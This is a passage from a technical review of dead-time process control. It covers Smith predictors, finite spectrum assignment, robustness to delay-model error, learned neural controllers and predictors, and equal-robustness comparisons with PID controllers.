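The first term is the measured deviation, enlarged by the growth it will undergo before a new correction arrives. The integral adds the adjustments still in the pipe, each with the growth that follows it. All of these quantities are available at time t. The controller can therefore calculate x(t + θ) and set

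u(t) = −(p + α)x(t + θ).

After one dead time the process obeys x′ = −αx, so the deviation decays at the chosen rate α. Suppose that p is 0.1 per second, the dead time is 10 seconds and a deviation of 1 degree suddenly appears. The controller responds at once to the 2.7 degrees that the deviation will reach after 10 seconds. The deviation still grows to 2.7 degrees before it shrinks, because no controller can affect the temperature until the dead time has passed.

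Manitius and Olbrot named this method *finite spectrum assignment* in 1979, although Mirkin traces its ideas to the late 1960s. The spectrum is the set of rates at which signals in the loop can grow or decay. A feedback loop with a delay normally has infinitely many such rates, which makes it awkward to design. In this example the method leaves only one, −α, and for a process with n state variables it leaves n. The integral covers only the last dead time, so it stays bounded as long as u does, whereas the undelayed model in a Smith predictor would diverge along with the unstable process.

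Artstein's *reduction* of 1982, which extends earlier work by Kwon and Pearson, reaches the same controller through a change of variable. Define

z(t) = e^(-pθ)x(t + θ),

with the prediction above in place of the future state. Differentiating gives

z′(t) = pz(t) + e^(-pθ)u(t).

This equation contains no delay, so a designer can apply any standard method to z. If z stays bounded, so does x. Because the argument does not need transfer functions, it also covers dead times that vary in a known way, such as those of a conveyor belt whose speed the operator records.

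Both methods assume that sensors measure the whole state. When they do not, the controller first needs an *observer*, a model that runs alongside the process and continually corrects its estimate of the state from the measurements. In *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) designed a controller that estimates the states of the process and of the delay together. A version with a slightly different correction closely resembles a Smith predictor and, like it, cannot stabilize most unstable processes. They are interested in movement control, where visual feedback reaches the human motor system 110 to 160 milliseconds late. Some researchers model the brain's compensation for this delay as a Smith predictor, and others model it as an observer.

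### The remaining price of instability

Prediction from the state stabilizes the process, but the loop becomes fragile as pθ grows. *Limitations for SISO systems* gives two facts that explain why. Let T be the response of the output to the setpoint in a loop where the controller acts on r − y. First, if the loop is stable, including all its internal signals, then T(p) = 1 at an unstable pole p. Second, by the *maximum modulus principle* of complex analysis, the largest magnitude of any stable transfer function at real frequencies is at least its magnitude at any point with a positive real part.

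A dead time leaves T(p) = 1 intact, because e^(-pθ) is not zero and so cannot cancel the pole. It also means that T must have the form T0e^(-θs), where T0 is now whatever remains of the response without the delay. Setting s = p gives T0(p)e^(-pθ) = 1, and therefore

T0(p) = e^(pθ).

By the maximum modulus principle, the peak of T0 over all frequencies is at least e^(pθ). The delay does not change the size of an oscillation, so T has the same peak.

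This peak limits how wrong the model may be. Suppose the real process equals the model multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is an unknown stable transfer function whose magnitude is at most ε at every frequency. The robust stability theorem in Mirkin's notes implies the loop is stable for every such δ only if ε times the peak of T is less than one. The guaranteed tolerance to relative model error is therefore at most e^(-pθ).

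| pθ | Peak of T0, at least | Guaranteed tolerance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 14% |
| 3 | 20 | 5% |

The tolerance halves each time the deviation doubles within the dead time. The bound holds for every linear controller with fixed settings, and actual designs usually tolerate less error. However, the bound assumes the worst possible error of a given size at all frequencies. Many models are least accurate for fast signals, and errors confined to frequencies far above p do less damage.

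A separate limit applies to how much error in the dead time a loop can tolerate. Mirkin proves that if a loop has an unstable pole p and a controller with fixed settings, its delay margin is always below 2/p. With p equal to 0.1 per second, an additional delay of 20 seconds is enough to destabilize the loop. In theory, controllers whose settings vary over time can escape this limit, but Mirkin considers the known method impractical.

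### Every stabilizing controller contains a predictor

The designs so far share one structure. Each has a primary controller, K̃, and an internal feedback block, Π, that accounts for adjustments still on their way:

u = K̃(r − y − Πu), with Π = G̃ − Ge^(-θs).

The Smith predictor uses G itself as G̃. Watanabe and Ito choose a different G̃. In finite spectrum assignment, Π is the integral over the last dead time. Every process of this kind, stable or unstable, has some delay-free G̃ that makes Π stable.

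*Every stabilizing dead-time controller has an observer-predictor-based structure* (Mirkin and Raskin, 2003) shows that all controllers that stabilize a system with dead time share a common structure. *State-space parametrization of all stabilizing dead-time controllers* (Raskin and Mirkin, 2003) describes its parts. An observer estimates the delayed state, a predictor carries the estimate forward by one dead time, and a feedback law acts on the result.

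Mirkin's notes give a short argument for the structure. Take any controller R that stabilizes the delayed process in an ordinary feedback loop, and define

K̃ = R/(1 − RΠ).

Putting this K̃ into the structure above returns exactly R. The two closed-loop denominators are related by

1 + RGe^(-θs) = (1 − RΠ)(1 + K̃G̃).

If Π is stable, R stabilizes the delayed process exactly when K̃ stabilizes the delay-free process G̃. Any stabilizing controller therefore consists of a predictor and a controller for a process without delay.

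The theorem concerns how engineers can rewrite a controller, and it does not imply that they must build a predictor explicitly. An ordinary PI controller that keeps a delayed process stable also fits the structure, although the resulting K̃ is a complicated expression with delays of its own. The theorem also does not rank controllers, since a sluggish one satisfies it as well as a fast one.

*Model predictive control* uses the prediction to plan adjustments as well as to keep the loop stable. At each sampling instant, the controller predicts how the output would respond to various sequences of future adjustments, picks the best sequence, makes only the first adjustment, and repeats the calculation at the next instant. If the dead time is ten samples, a new adjustment can't change the output over the next ten samples. The controller predicts the output for that period from the adjustments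 already sent, as a Smith predictor does, and optimizes the output after it.

*Dynamic matrix control*, a widely used industrial version, adds the latest value of y − yn to every future prediction. Like the Smith predictor, it therefore assumes that a deviation will keep its present size. In 2016, Lima and colleagues used the filter from the filtered Smith predictor at this step, and *Control of dead-time process* reports that this can improve either robustness or disturbance rejection.

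The main advantage of model predictive control is that it can respect limits, such as a valve that cannot open beyond 100 per cent. The other designs, in their basic form, assume that the process receives whatever control signal u the formula yields. In 1999 O'Dwyer and Ringwood already cited a review with hundreds of industrial applications of model predictive control. They found this notable because plant engineers are reluctant to give up PID control.

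A controller that plans within an input limit is still bound by it, and on an unstable process the dead time makes the limit more restrictive. If the input cannot exceed u_max in either direction, the process x′ = px + u can return to its setpoint only while the deviation is smaller than u_max/p. If no earlier corrections are still due to take effect, a new deviation grows by a factor of e^(pθ) before the first correction arrives, so no controller can bring the process back unless the deviation is smaller than e^(-pθ)u_max/p when it appears.

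## How much model error can it tolerate?

A nominal model is never exact, and it gets worse as flows change and valves wear. Because of this error, the signal y − yn, which the controller treats as a disturbance, also contains part of the effect of the controller's own adjustments. The controller reacts to this part one dead time late, as it would with plain feedback, so the loop can oscillate again.

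### The stability equation with a wrong model

Let the real process be Ge^(-θs) and the nominal model G_n e^(-θ_n s). Their difference is

E = Ge^(-θs) − G_n e^(-θ_n s).

Without disturbances y − yn equals Eu, so the primary controller receives y_f = (G_n + E)u. Substituting this into u = K(r − y_f) gives

(1 + KG_n + KE)u = Kr.

The loop can sustain a signal by itself wherever the bracket is zero. Stability therefore depends on the solutions of

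1 + KG_n + KE = 0.

If the model is exact, E is zero and this is the equation of the imaginary loop without dead time. Otherwise, divide by 1 + KG_n to get

1 + M = 0, with M = KE/(1 + KG_n).

M describes one trip around the loop that the model error creates. When an adjustment has an effect that the model did not predict, the controller responds with another adjustment. If |M(iω)| is below one at every frequency, the signal shrinks on every trip and the loop is stable. This is the *small-gain condition*, which Wafi proves for a Smith predictor with simultaneous errors in the dynamics and the dead time. The proof assumes a linear controller, a constant dead time, a stable process and a stable model. A loop that fails the condition may still be stable, because the condition does not test whether the returning signal has the right phase to reinforce itself.

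Suppose now that only the dead time is wrong, by the delay error Δ = θ − θ_n. Then

|M(iω)| = |T0(iω)| · 2|sin(ωΔ/2)|,

where T0 = KG_n/(1 + KG_n) is again the response of the loop without dead time. The sine comes from subtracting two copies of the same oscillation, one shifted by Δ. If the shift is a small part of a cycle, the copies nearly cancel. If it is half a cycle, they have opposite signs and their difference is twice the size of either.

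Since 2|sin(ωΔ/2)| is never larger than |ωΔ|, there is also a simpler test. The loop is stable if

|Δ| × (peak of |sT0| over all frequencies) < 1.

A fast primary controller keeps T0 close to one up to high frequencies, where even a small delay error is a large fraction of a cycle, so the model's dead time must be accurate.

### Which errors matter most?

In the earlier example, the process is e^(-s)/(s + 1) and λ = 0.3 seconds, so T0 = 1/(0.3s + 1). If the real gain is 1 + δ times the modelled gain, then M = δT0e^(-s). Because |T0| never exceeds one, the loop tolerates any gain error under 100 per cent. If the real time constant is τ instead of 1 second, the peak of |M| is |τ − 1|/(τ + 0.3), which is below one for every τ above 0.35 seconds.

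For the dead time, |sT0| approaches 1/0.3 at high frequencies, so the simple test guarantees stability only for delay errors below 0.3 seconds. The full small-gain condition extends this to 0.44 seconds. The table compares these guarantees with the actual limits, found by solving the stability equation. Each row assumes the other two values are correct.

| Quantity | Value in the model | Range that the small-gain condition guarantees | Actual stable range around the model's value |
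|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.25 |
| Time constant (s) | 1 | above 0.35 | above 0.35 |
| Dead time (s) | 1 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.55 to 1.48 |

The real gain can be twice the modelled gain, and the real time constant ten times the modelled one, without making the loop unstable. The loop does become unstable if the dead time is 50 per cent too long.

Errors in gain and delay also add up. If the real gain is 30 per cent above the modelled gain, the tolerable delay error in this example shrinks to 0.36 seconds in either direction. Larsson and Hägglund, in *Robustness Margins Separating Process Dynamics Uncertainties*, note that the classic margins give no guarantee when several properties of a process change at once. They propose a measure that treats errors in the dead time separately from all others. The small-gain condition can also handle combined errors, since E contains all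 of them.

All these limits concern stability alone. Well inside them, a loop may already oscillate for longer than a plant can accept.

### Why can a delay estimate that is too long cause instability?

With a delay error, the stability equation of the example becomes

0.3s + 1 − e^(-s) + e^(-(1+Δ)s) = 0.

Grimholt and Skogestad report that the loop is unstable for Δ between −0.66 and −0.45, between 0.48 and 0.85, and above 1.38. (With λ at exactly 0.3, the last limit is about 1.36.) The first interval is surprising because the real dead time there is shorter than the modelled one, whereas a PID controller becomes unstable only when the dead time is longer than expected.

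Suppose the real dead time is 0.4 seconds, so Δ is −0.6. After a setpoint step from 0 to 1, the output starts to rise at t = 0.4, but yn stays at zero until t = 1. By t = 0.8 the output has reached 0.74. Because yn is still zero, the controller treats this entire rise as a disturbance and adds it to y0, which is 0.55 at that moment. This counts the effect of the same control action twice, once in y0 and once in the measured output. The sum is 1.28, so the controller corrects for an apparent overshoot of 28 per cent although the output is still below the setpoint.

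The controller's cuts then reach the output. By t = 1.4 the output has fallen back to about 0.4, while yn has risen to 0.74. The difference now has the opposite sign, so the controller pushes the other way, and the swings grow.

If the real dead time is longer than the modelled one, the controller instead overlooks some adjustments for a while and adds too much.

The gaps between the intervals have a similar explanation. An oscillation can sustain itself only if M equals −1. Since the factor 2|sin(ωΔ/2)| is at most 2, |T0| must be at least one half. Morărescu, Niculescu and Gu derive this from a triangle in *On the geometry of stability regions of Smith predictors subject to delay*. The three terms of the equation have sizes 1, |T0| and |T0|, and they can add up to zero only if the two sides of length |T0| are together at least as long as the side of length 1. At every frequency where |T0|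 is at least one half, some combination of modelled dead time and delay error lets the oscillation persist.

In the example, |T0| falls to one half at 5.8 radians per second. With a modelled dead time of 1 second, the magnitude of the predictor's loop transfer function exceeds one in two frequency ranges below that. The first is the usual low-frequency range, up to 0.8 radians per second. The second is from 4.8 to 5.5 radians per second, where a cycle takes 1.1 to 1.3 seconds.

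A delay error of about 0.6 seconds in either direction is half of such a fast cycle, so the measurement and the delayed prediction move in opposite directions and their difference is as large as possible. An error of 1.2 seconds is a full cycle, so the two signals nearly coincide at these frequencies and stability returns. When the error exceeds 1.36 seconds, a slow oscillation grows, with a cycle of about 8 seconds, as in any loop with too much delay.

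The second stable range has little practical use, because a dead time that drifts from 1 to 2.2 seconds has to pass through the unstable range first.

### Good margins with almost no tolerance

Engineers often judge a loop by its phase margin and its *gain margin*, the factor by which the loop gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable. For a Smith predictor, both margins can look good even when a small error in the modelled delay would make the loop unstable. The table shows how the example changes with λ. All times are in seconds, and the modelled dead time is 1 second.

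| λ | Gain margin | Phase margin | Tolerated if the real dead time is shorter | Tolerated if it is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 68° | any error | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 64° | any error | 1.63 |
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 62° | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 60° | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Mirkin analyses the same loop and finds that between the second and third rows, when λ falls below about 0.335 dead times, the delay margin drops suddenly from 1.40 to 0.67 dead times. Overestimating the delay then becomes dangerous too. At this point, the loop transfer function reaches magnitude one at a second, much higher frequency. The delay margin is the phase margin divided by the frequency, so it is small there even though the phase margin is large. For λ = 0.3, calculating the delay margin from the first crossover alone would give 1.36 seconds, three times the true value.

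As λ approaches zero, more of these crossovers appear at ever higher frequencies. The gain margin approaches 2 and the phase margin 60 degrees, both respectable, but the delay margin approaches zero. Palmor described this effect in a 1980 paper on the stability of Smith's controller. Mirkin says the design method tempts engineers to keep raising the gain, because they tune K for a process without delay and see no reason to stop.

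Some tunings tolerate no delay error. Michiels and Niculescu studied this case in *On the delay sensitivity of Smith Predictors* (2003). If |T0| stays above one half however high the frequency, even a tiny delay error Δ can make the loop unstable, because the sine factor equals 2 at the frequency π/Δ. Morărescu and colleagues restate the requirement for avoiding this, called *practical stability*, for a process 1/(s + a) whose primary controller has a proportional and a derivative term, K = k1(k2s + 1). The product k1k2 must lie between −1/3 and 1. With k1 = 2 and k2 = 1/4, the product is 0.5 and |T0| levels off at one third, so the loop tolerates some error. With a product of 1.5, arbitrarily small delay errors can make the loop unstable, but a simulation with the exact dead time would not show the problem.

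*Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* (Appeltans and Michiels, 2023) describes a MATLAB package that computes whether a loop stays stable under all sufficiently small changes in its delays. The paper also applies it to a Smith predictor for many combinations of modelled dead time and delay error, but the equation printed for that example has the wrong sign in front of the mismatch term.

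The longer the dead time, the smaller the percentage error the predictor can tolerate in it. *Predictive Control* gives delay margins for the process with a time constant of 1 second and a primary PI controller with a gain of 1.8. The margin is 27 per cent for a dead time of 2 seconds and 7 per cent for 8 seconds, but in absolute terms these are almost the same, 0.54 and 0.56 seconds. The speed of the primary controller sets the tolerance in seconds, so if the dead time is four times as long and the controller speed is unchanged, the percentage error in the dead time must be four times smaller. The chapter's rule of thumb is that the relative error must stay below 1/(ω_b θ), where ω_b is the bandwidth of the loop without dead time and θ is the dead time.

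In the same example, the predictor, treated as a single block, is unstable on its own when the dead time exceeds 2.99 seconds. Feedback through the real process stabilizes it, so if the sensor froze at a constant reading, the control signal would swing more and more widely until the valve reached its limits.

The chemical tank, with a dead time of 93.9 seconds and a λ of about 14 seconds, is a more realistic case. For a T0 of the form 1/(λs + 1), the small-gain condition guarantees stability up to a delay error of 1.48λ, which is about 21 seconds, or 22 per cent of the dead time. If the dead time came from flow through a pipe, an 18 per cent fall in the flow alone would use up this allowance.

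### Unstable processes and varying delays

The small-gain condition above does not cover unstable processes, where the factor e^(pθ) limits the tolerance of any controller. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (Ponomarev, 2015) examines controllers that predict from the measured state. Artstein's change of variable removes the delay from the equations if the model is exact. Otherwise, an integral over past control signals, weighted by the error in the model's predictions, remains in the control law and brings the delay back into the loop. Ponomarev proves that the loop stays stable if this weight is small enough. The result covers errors in the process parameters and in the delays, but Ponomarev describes the bounds as quite conservative.

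The condition also assumes that the dead time is constant, even if the engineer has the wrong value. Delays in a communication network change from message to message. *From classical to Networked Control* (2020) lists several designs that use a Smith predictor in a loop with such delays, including one that controls an optical oven over the internet using a moving average of the measured delays. It notes that these designs use only constant or averaged delays and include no stability analysis for varying ones. The average delay is a poor guide to safety, because small fluctuations can produce the same average as large ones that exceed the loop's tolerance.

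For predictors that use the measured state, *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) closes part of this gap. It gives inequalities that an engineer can check when the controller assumes a constant delay but the real delay varies around it. The delay can change at any rate, provided the variation is small enough to satisfy the inequalities.

### How to make the loop more tolerant

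The simplest remedy is a slower primary controller. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the example more than triples the tolerance for a longer dead time and makes a shorter one harmless, but it also slows the response to setpoint changes and disturbances. Keviczky and Bányász conclude in *Influence of Time-Delay Mismatch on Robustness and Performance* that when the delay is uncertain, the designer can get acceptable robustness only by settling for less performance.

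A filter on the unpredicted part of the measurement affects only the response to disturbances, as long as the model is right. If F filters y − yn before the predictor adds it to y0, the stability equation becomes

1 + KG_n + KFE = 0,

so F multiplies M directly. In the example, take λ = 0.3 and F = 1/(0.3s + 1), which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. The fast range of frequencies in which a half-cycle error did the damage is then harmless. The loop remains stable for any real dead time between zero and 2.69 seconds, compared with 0.55 to 1.48 without the filter. The response to setpoint changes keeps its time constant of 0.3 seconds. After the first dead time, the controller needs 1.75 seconds instead of 1.17 to remove 98 per cent of a sudden disturbance at the output.

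The previous section's filter for the stirred tank has the opposite effect, because it amplifies fast changes and so raises M. By the simple test, it cuts the delay error that the loop is guaranteed to tolerate from 5 seconds to about 1.4. Because the same filter affects both recovery speed and tolerance, a designer has to balance the two, and the right choice depends on how well the dead time is known.

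In *Lyapunov Tools for Predictor Feedbacks for Delay Systems*, Krstic adds a low-pass filter to a controller that predicts from the measured state, and studies how well the filtered controller tolerates an error in the assumed delay. Mondié and Michiels had earlier proposed this filter because it makes the loop robust to a different error, which arises because a computer has to replace the integral over the last dead time with a finite sum.

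A third approach includes the uncertainty in the tuning. Grimholt and Skogestad describe a 2009 proposal by Larsson and Hägglund in which the designer limits the sensitivity peak, Ms, for every delay error in a chosen range, not only for the modelled dead time. This rules out tunings that work well at the modelled dead time but become unstable near it. The engineer needs to know the range, however.

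Ingimundarson and Hägglund suggested in 2002 that the magnitude of the loop transfer function should stay below one at all frequencies above its first crossover. The loop can then become unstable only if the dead time is longer than modelled. In the example, this requires λ above 0.335 seconds. Grimholt and Skogestad warn that a loop just inside this limit is still fragile, since a process gain slightly higher than modelled can push the second peak above one.

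The controller could also estimate the dead time while it runs. Wafi analyses a method that uses a recording of the control signal and the output. The method calculates the output the model would have produced with a candidate dead time, then adjusts the candidate to reduce the squared difference from the recorded output. If the rest of the model is exact and the first guess is close enough, the estimate converges to the true dead time.

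The control signal and the output must also vary enough during the recording to identify the dead time. If both are constant, every dead time fits equally well. If they oscillate steadily, an estimate that is off by a full cycle fits as well as the correct one. Sensor noise or a wrong gain can make a wrong dead time fit best.

Wafi's proof covers only a fixed recording. When the estimate feeds back into the predictor, it changes the control signal and therefore the data used for the next estimate. The loop may also become unstable before the estimate improves, so an adaptive predictor must still be able to tolerate its initial error.

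### Learned controllers and learned predictors

Wafi mainly studies a Smith predictor whose primary controller is a neural network. Wafi trains the network by reinforcement learning on a simulated process without delay, with a higher reward the closer the output is to the setpoint. Wafi then fixes the network's weights and uses it as K, with y_f as its input instead of the measurement. As in Smith's original design, the controller is developed for the process without delay and the predictor handles the delay, but here the controller is trained instead of tuned.

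The test process has a time constant of 156 seconds, and its valve sticks until the command has moved far enough. Wafi compares the network with a PID controller and a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal linear controller, for dead times from 5 to 300 seconds. Without a predictor, the network works on the stable process for dead times up to about 20 seconds and gets worse beyond that. The two classical controllers also get worse, and their outputs diverge at 300 seconds.

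The published responses with a predictor show similar tracking across the dead times tested, but they come from an unstable version of the process, which a standard Smith predictor cannot stabilize. A deviation in this version doubles about every 108 seconds, so even a small unmodelled disturbance at the input would eventually grow out of control. A simulation of limited length can miss this growth. Wafi therefore presents the responses as evidence about the tested cases, not as a guarantee of stability.

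None of the paper's theorems covers the combination it tests, a neural network controller with a predictor. The small-gain condition needs a linear controller and a stable process. A second test compares the *ν-gap*, a measure of the difference between two processes, with the controller's stability margin. It also needs a linear controller, or a network that behaves like one near its operating point. For the stable process, the gap to the version without delay grows from 0.11 at a dead time of 5 seconds to 0.96 at 300 seconds, out of a maximum of 1. Without a stability margin for the network, these figures can't be used to tell whether it will keep the delayed process stable. A third condition applies to neural networks and holds for any constant dead time, but it assumes that the process is stable and that the network receives the measured state directly, without a predictor.

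Other researchers keep a conventional controller and train a network to make the predictions. For a nonlinear process, there is usually no simple formula for the state one dead time ahead, so the controller has to solve equations numerically at every step. A *neural operator*, a network that takes whole functions as input, can learn to predict that state from the present state and the control signal over the last dead time. *Delay-adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems with Approximate Neural Operator Predictors* (2025) combines such a network with an online estimate of an unknown delay, and describes this as the first result of its kind. On a model of two proteins that activate and repress each other, the network made the prediction about 15 times faster. *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays via delay-adaptive neural operator approximate predictors* (2025) applies the approach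 to models of a biological clock in *E. coli* bacteria and of a chemostat, a vessel in which microbes grow under a steady flow of nutrients.

*Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) extends the method to processes with several inputs, each with its own delay. It proves *semiglobal practical stability*, which means that for any bounded set of starting states, a sufficiently accurate network brings the process close to its target, though not necessarily all the way there. The accuracy needed depends on the set, so a network trained for small deviations is not guaranteed to work for large ones.

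*Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (March 2026) deals with measurements that arrive only at intervals. *Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Input and Measurement Delays* (March 2026) considers delays that change over time. The controller then has to work out how far ahead to predict, and a neural network approximates this horizon.

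These networks approximate the prediction given by a set of process equations. They make the calculation faster, and the proofs account for the network's approximation error. If the equations themselves are wrong, even a perfectly trained network reproduces the wrong prediction, and the controller again reacts to the effects of its own adjustments as if they were disturbances.

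## Is it better than a well-tuned PID controller?

Tighter tuning makes a loop faster but usually less tolerant of model errors. A demonstration that a Smith predictor beats a PID controller is therefore weak evidence unless both loops are equally robust. In the chemical tank example, the predictor settled in a quarter of the time the PI controller took, but its gain was five times higher. Grimholt and Skogestad compared the controllers at equal robustness. They concluded that a PID controller is better in almost all cases and that engineers can safely forget the Smith predictor.

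### Four processes at equal robustness

All four test processes have a dead time of 1. For each process, an optimiser searched for the PI, PID and Smith predictor settings that gave the smallest error within a robustness limit. The limit applied to both the sensitivity peak, Ms, and the corresponding peak of the setpoint response, which is rarely the larger. The predictor used an exact model and a PI primary controller.

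The error is the *integrated absolute error*, ∫|y − r| dt, after a sudden and lasting disturbance. One disturbance entered at the process input, and another was added directly to the output. The output disturbance has the same effect as a setpoint change, except that an operator cannot soften it by changing the setpoint gradually. Grimholt and Skogestad divided each error by the lowest error a PI controller can reach for that disturbance alone at an Ms of 1.59, then averaged the two results. The table compares this score with that of the best PI controller when Ms is limited to 1.69.

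| Process | Time constant / dead time | Smith predictor | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure delay | 0 | 11% better | Same as PI |
| Balanced | 1 | 23% better | 27% better |
| Slow | 8 | 17% better | 33% better |
| Nearly integrating | 20 | 8% worse | 35% better |

The predictor beats PI control on three of the processes, but PID control beats both wherever a derivative term helps. A derivative term does not help on a pure delay, so the best PID controller there is a PI controller. Grimholt and Skogestad consider PID the fair comparison because a derivative term adds about as much complexity as a predictor.

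The small gain on the pure delay surprised them, since engineers would expect a predictor to help most with this kind of process. The way error is measured explains part of the result. Under any controller, a disturbance of size 1 keeps its full size for one dead time, which adds 1.00 to the error. At an Ms of 1.59, the total error is 1.61 with PI control and 1.45 with the predictor. The predictor therefore reduces the total by 10 per cent, but it reduces the part that a controller can influence by 26 per cent.

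### Why slow processes favour PID

On the nearly integrating process, at an Ms of 1.59, the predictor's error is 36 per cent lower than with PI control after the output disturbance, but 84 per cent higher after the input disturbance.

The difference follows from the integral term. Suppose a disturbance d enters at the input and stays. The control signal must eventually change by −d to balance it. In a PI or PID controller only the integral term can hold this change, because the other terms return to zero with the error. The accumulated error therefore has the size

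(T_i/K_c)d.

The primary controller of a Smith predictor acts on the error minus y0 − yn, the predicted effect of adjustments still on their way. Over the whole recovery, this correction adds up to the process gain k times the dead time θ times the final change in u. The integral term has to make up for it, so the accumulated error becomes

(T_i/K_c + kθ)d.

The integrated absolute error cannot be smaller than this. A more aggressive primary controller shrinks only the first term, so the predictor's error can never fall below kθd. A PI controller does not have this limit. On a slow process it can use a high gain without losing robustness, and in the nearly integrating case its T_i/K_c is 0.61, compared with the predictor's minimum of 1.

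*Face-off* (2025), an article by Peter Morgan and Greg McMillan in the trade magazine *Control*, gives an example with a dead time of 30 seconds, a time constant of 200 seconds and a process gain of 1. With a primary controller gain of 8 and an integral time of 200 seconds, the formula gives 30 + 200/8 = 55 seconds for a disturbance of size 1, which matches their simulation. An ordinary PI controller had 22 seconds. After a setpoint change, the predictor had the lower figure, at 58 seconds compared with 75 for the PI controller.

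The best controller in the article was a PID controller with a delay in the feedback path that produces its integral action. Its errors were 6.7 seconds after the disturbance and 38 seconds after the setpoint change. This controller is Hägglund's predictive PI controller with a derivative term added, so it also contains a predictor, though a simpler one. However, the article does not compare the controllers at equal robustness, and on this slow process the Smith predictor better tolerated a 50 per cent error in the assumed dead time.

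The floor of kθd applies to the original predictor. For the stirred tank and pipe in the third section, the filter cuts the accumulated error from 150 to about 27 degree-seconds, well below the floor of 100.

### The sudden fall in delay margin

As Grimholt and Skogestad relax the limit on Ms, the delay margins of the PI and PID loops shrink gradually, but the predictor's margin drops suddenly when the second, high-frequency crossover from the previous section appears. This happens at an Ms of 1.63 for the pure delay and at 1.80, 1.82 and 1.84 for the other three processes. Ms does not predict this drop because it describes the loop with the dead time exactly as modelled.

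The predictor beats PID on only one process in the table, the pure delay. Its 11 per cent gain there is at 1.69, after the margin has fallen, so Grimholt and Skogestad argue that delay errors make the gain unattainable in practice. But their figures also show a 10 per cent gain at 1.59, before the margin falls. For the other three processes, the margin has not yet fallen at 1.69. The case against the predictor on those processes is that PID has lower error, and sensitivity to delay becomes decisive only with tighter tuning.

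*Dead-Time Compensation and Performance Monitoring in Process Control* (Ingimundarson, 2003) includes a comparison that Ingimundarson and Hägglund first published in 2002. The predictor's λ is 0.34 dead times, just on the safe side of the fall. The PI and PID controllers have the best settings that are at least as robust as the predictor, by a measure that combines the two peaks. The comparison covers only input disturbances, although Ingimundarson and Hägglund note that the predictor's main strength is setpoint response.

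When the time constant equalled the dead time, the predictor's error was at least 25 per cent lower than with PI control. PID control was about as good as the predictor when the time constant was shorter than the dead time, and better when it was longer. The predictor could have beaten PID on the delay-dominated processes only with a smaller delay margin. Ingimundarson and Hägglund also measured how the errors grew when they changed the gain, time constant and dead time of a balanced process. No controller was much more sensitive than the others, and the PID controller reacted most strongly to a change in dead time. A cautiously tuned predictor is therefore not necessarily more fragile than PID.

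In *Comparison Between Robust PID and Predictive PI Controllers* (2012), Larsson and Hägglund applied their 2009 proposal to limit the peaks for every delay error in a chosen range, here 10 per cent in either direction. They also limited how strongly sensor noise could move the control signal. They gave the predictive PI controller as many settings as the PID controller and tested both on 82 processes typical of industry. For most, the two controllers' errors were within about 10 per cent of each other. PID was clearly better on integrating processes and on some very slow ones.

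### Do better predictors and models change the result?

Grimholt and Skogestad tested the original predictor on first-order processes, so the results might differ for a modified predictor or a more complicated process. *Performance and Robustness of Smith Predictor Control and Comparison with PID Control* applies the same kind of test to five first-order and nine second-order processes. On the second-order processes, the original predictor was slightly better than optimal PI and PID control, but the study concludes that slightly tighter PID tuning could easily make up the difference. Even predictors with a modest Ms tended to become unstable when the delay varied.

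In *When is PID a good choice?*, Soltesz and Cervin (2018) ask how much any linear controller could improve on PID. Their question covers the Smith predictor and its filtered version, because both are linear. For a process with a dead time of 1 and a time constant of 4, the best PID controller had an error of 1.22 after an input disturbance. The best controller their search found had an error of 1.08, 11 per cent less, under the same limits on robustness and sensor noise amplification.

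They repeated the search for 124 stable processes. Under the strictest noise limit, the improvement over PID never exceeded 50 per cent. Under a looser limit it reached a factor of 2.4, and with no limit a factor of 21. Hägglund and Guzmán, in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world* (2024), cite the 50 per cent figure as evidence that PID is close to optimal, but do not mention that it depends on the noise limit. Much larger gains are possible in some loops if the sensor is quiet and the actuator can follow rapid changes.

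Julio Normey-Rico, who helped develop the filtered Smith predictor, compared it with PID in a 2018 plenary lecture, *PID control of dead-time processes*. He recommended PID when the model is poor and the loop has to be very robust, even if the delay is long. He recommended the filtered predictor when the model is good and the plant needs a fast response, even if the delay is short.

Ribeiro da Silva, Flesch and Normey-Rico (2020) tested this advice in *Controlling industrial dead-time systems*. They measured error only from when a controller could first affect the output, which leaves out the unavoidable error that both controllers share. One test process has a dead time of 2 seconds and tends to oscillate by itself. In the robust case, they designed both controllers from a rough first-order model. In the fast case, they used the exact model and tuned both to an Ms of 2.

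| Tuning | Error, PID | Error, filtered predictor | Delay margin, PID (s) | Delay margin, filtered predictor (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, rough model | 21.1 | 20.2 | 5.53 | 5.66 |
| Fast, exact model | 18.7 | 11.8 | 3.87 | 0.52 |

With robust tuning, the two controllers perform practically the same. With fast tuning, the predictor's error is 37 per cent lower, but the loop becomes unstable if the dead time changes by about a quarter. Part of the gap may come from the PID design, because the software minimised only the error after disturbances and the score also includes a setpoint change.

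This pattern held for both long and short delays, and Ribeiro da Silva and colleagues conclude that the choice depends more on the quality of the model than on the length of the dead time. On an unstable process, the filtered predictor had a lower error and a larger delay margin than PID. With a dead time of 1 second and fast tuning, the margin was 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.06 for PID. The PID settings came from a rule that approximates the filtered predictor at low frequencies, so better PID tuning might narrow this gap.

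In an example from Normey-Rico's lecture, the filtered predictor performed 40 per cent better than a PID controller optimised for an Ms of 2 when the modelled delay was correct. When the real delay was 20 per cent longer or shorter than modelled, the two gave similar responses. The original Smith predictor was unstable in this test, but the filtered version remained stable for delay errors of up to 35 per cent.

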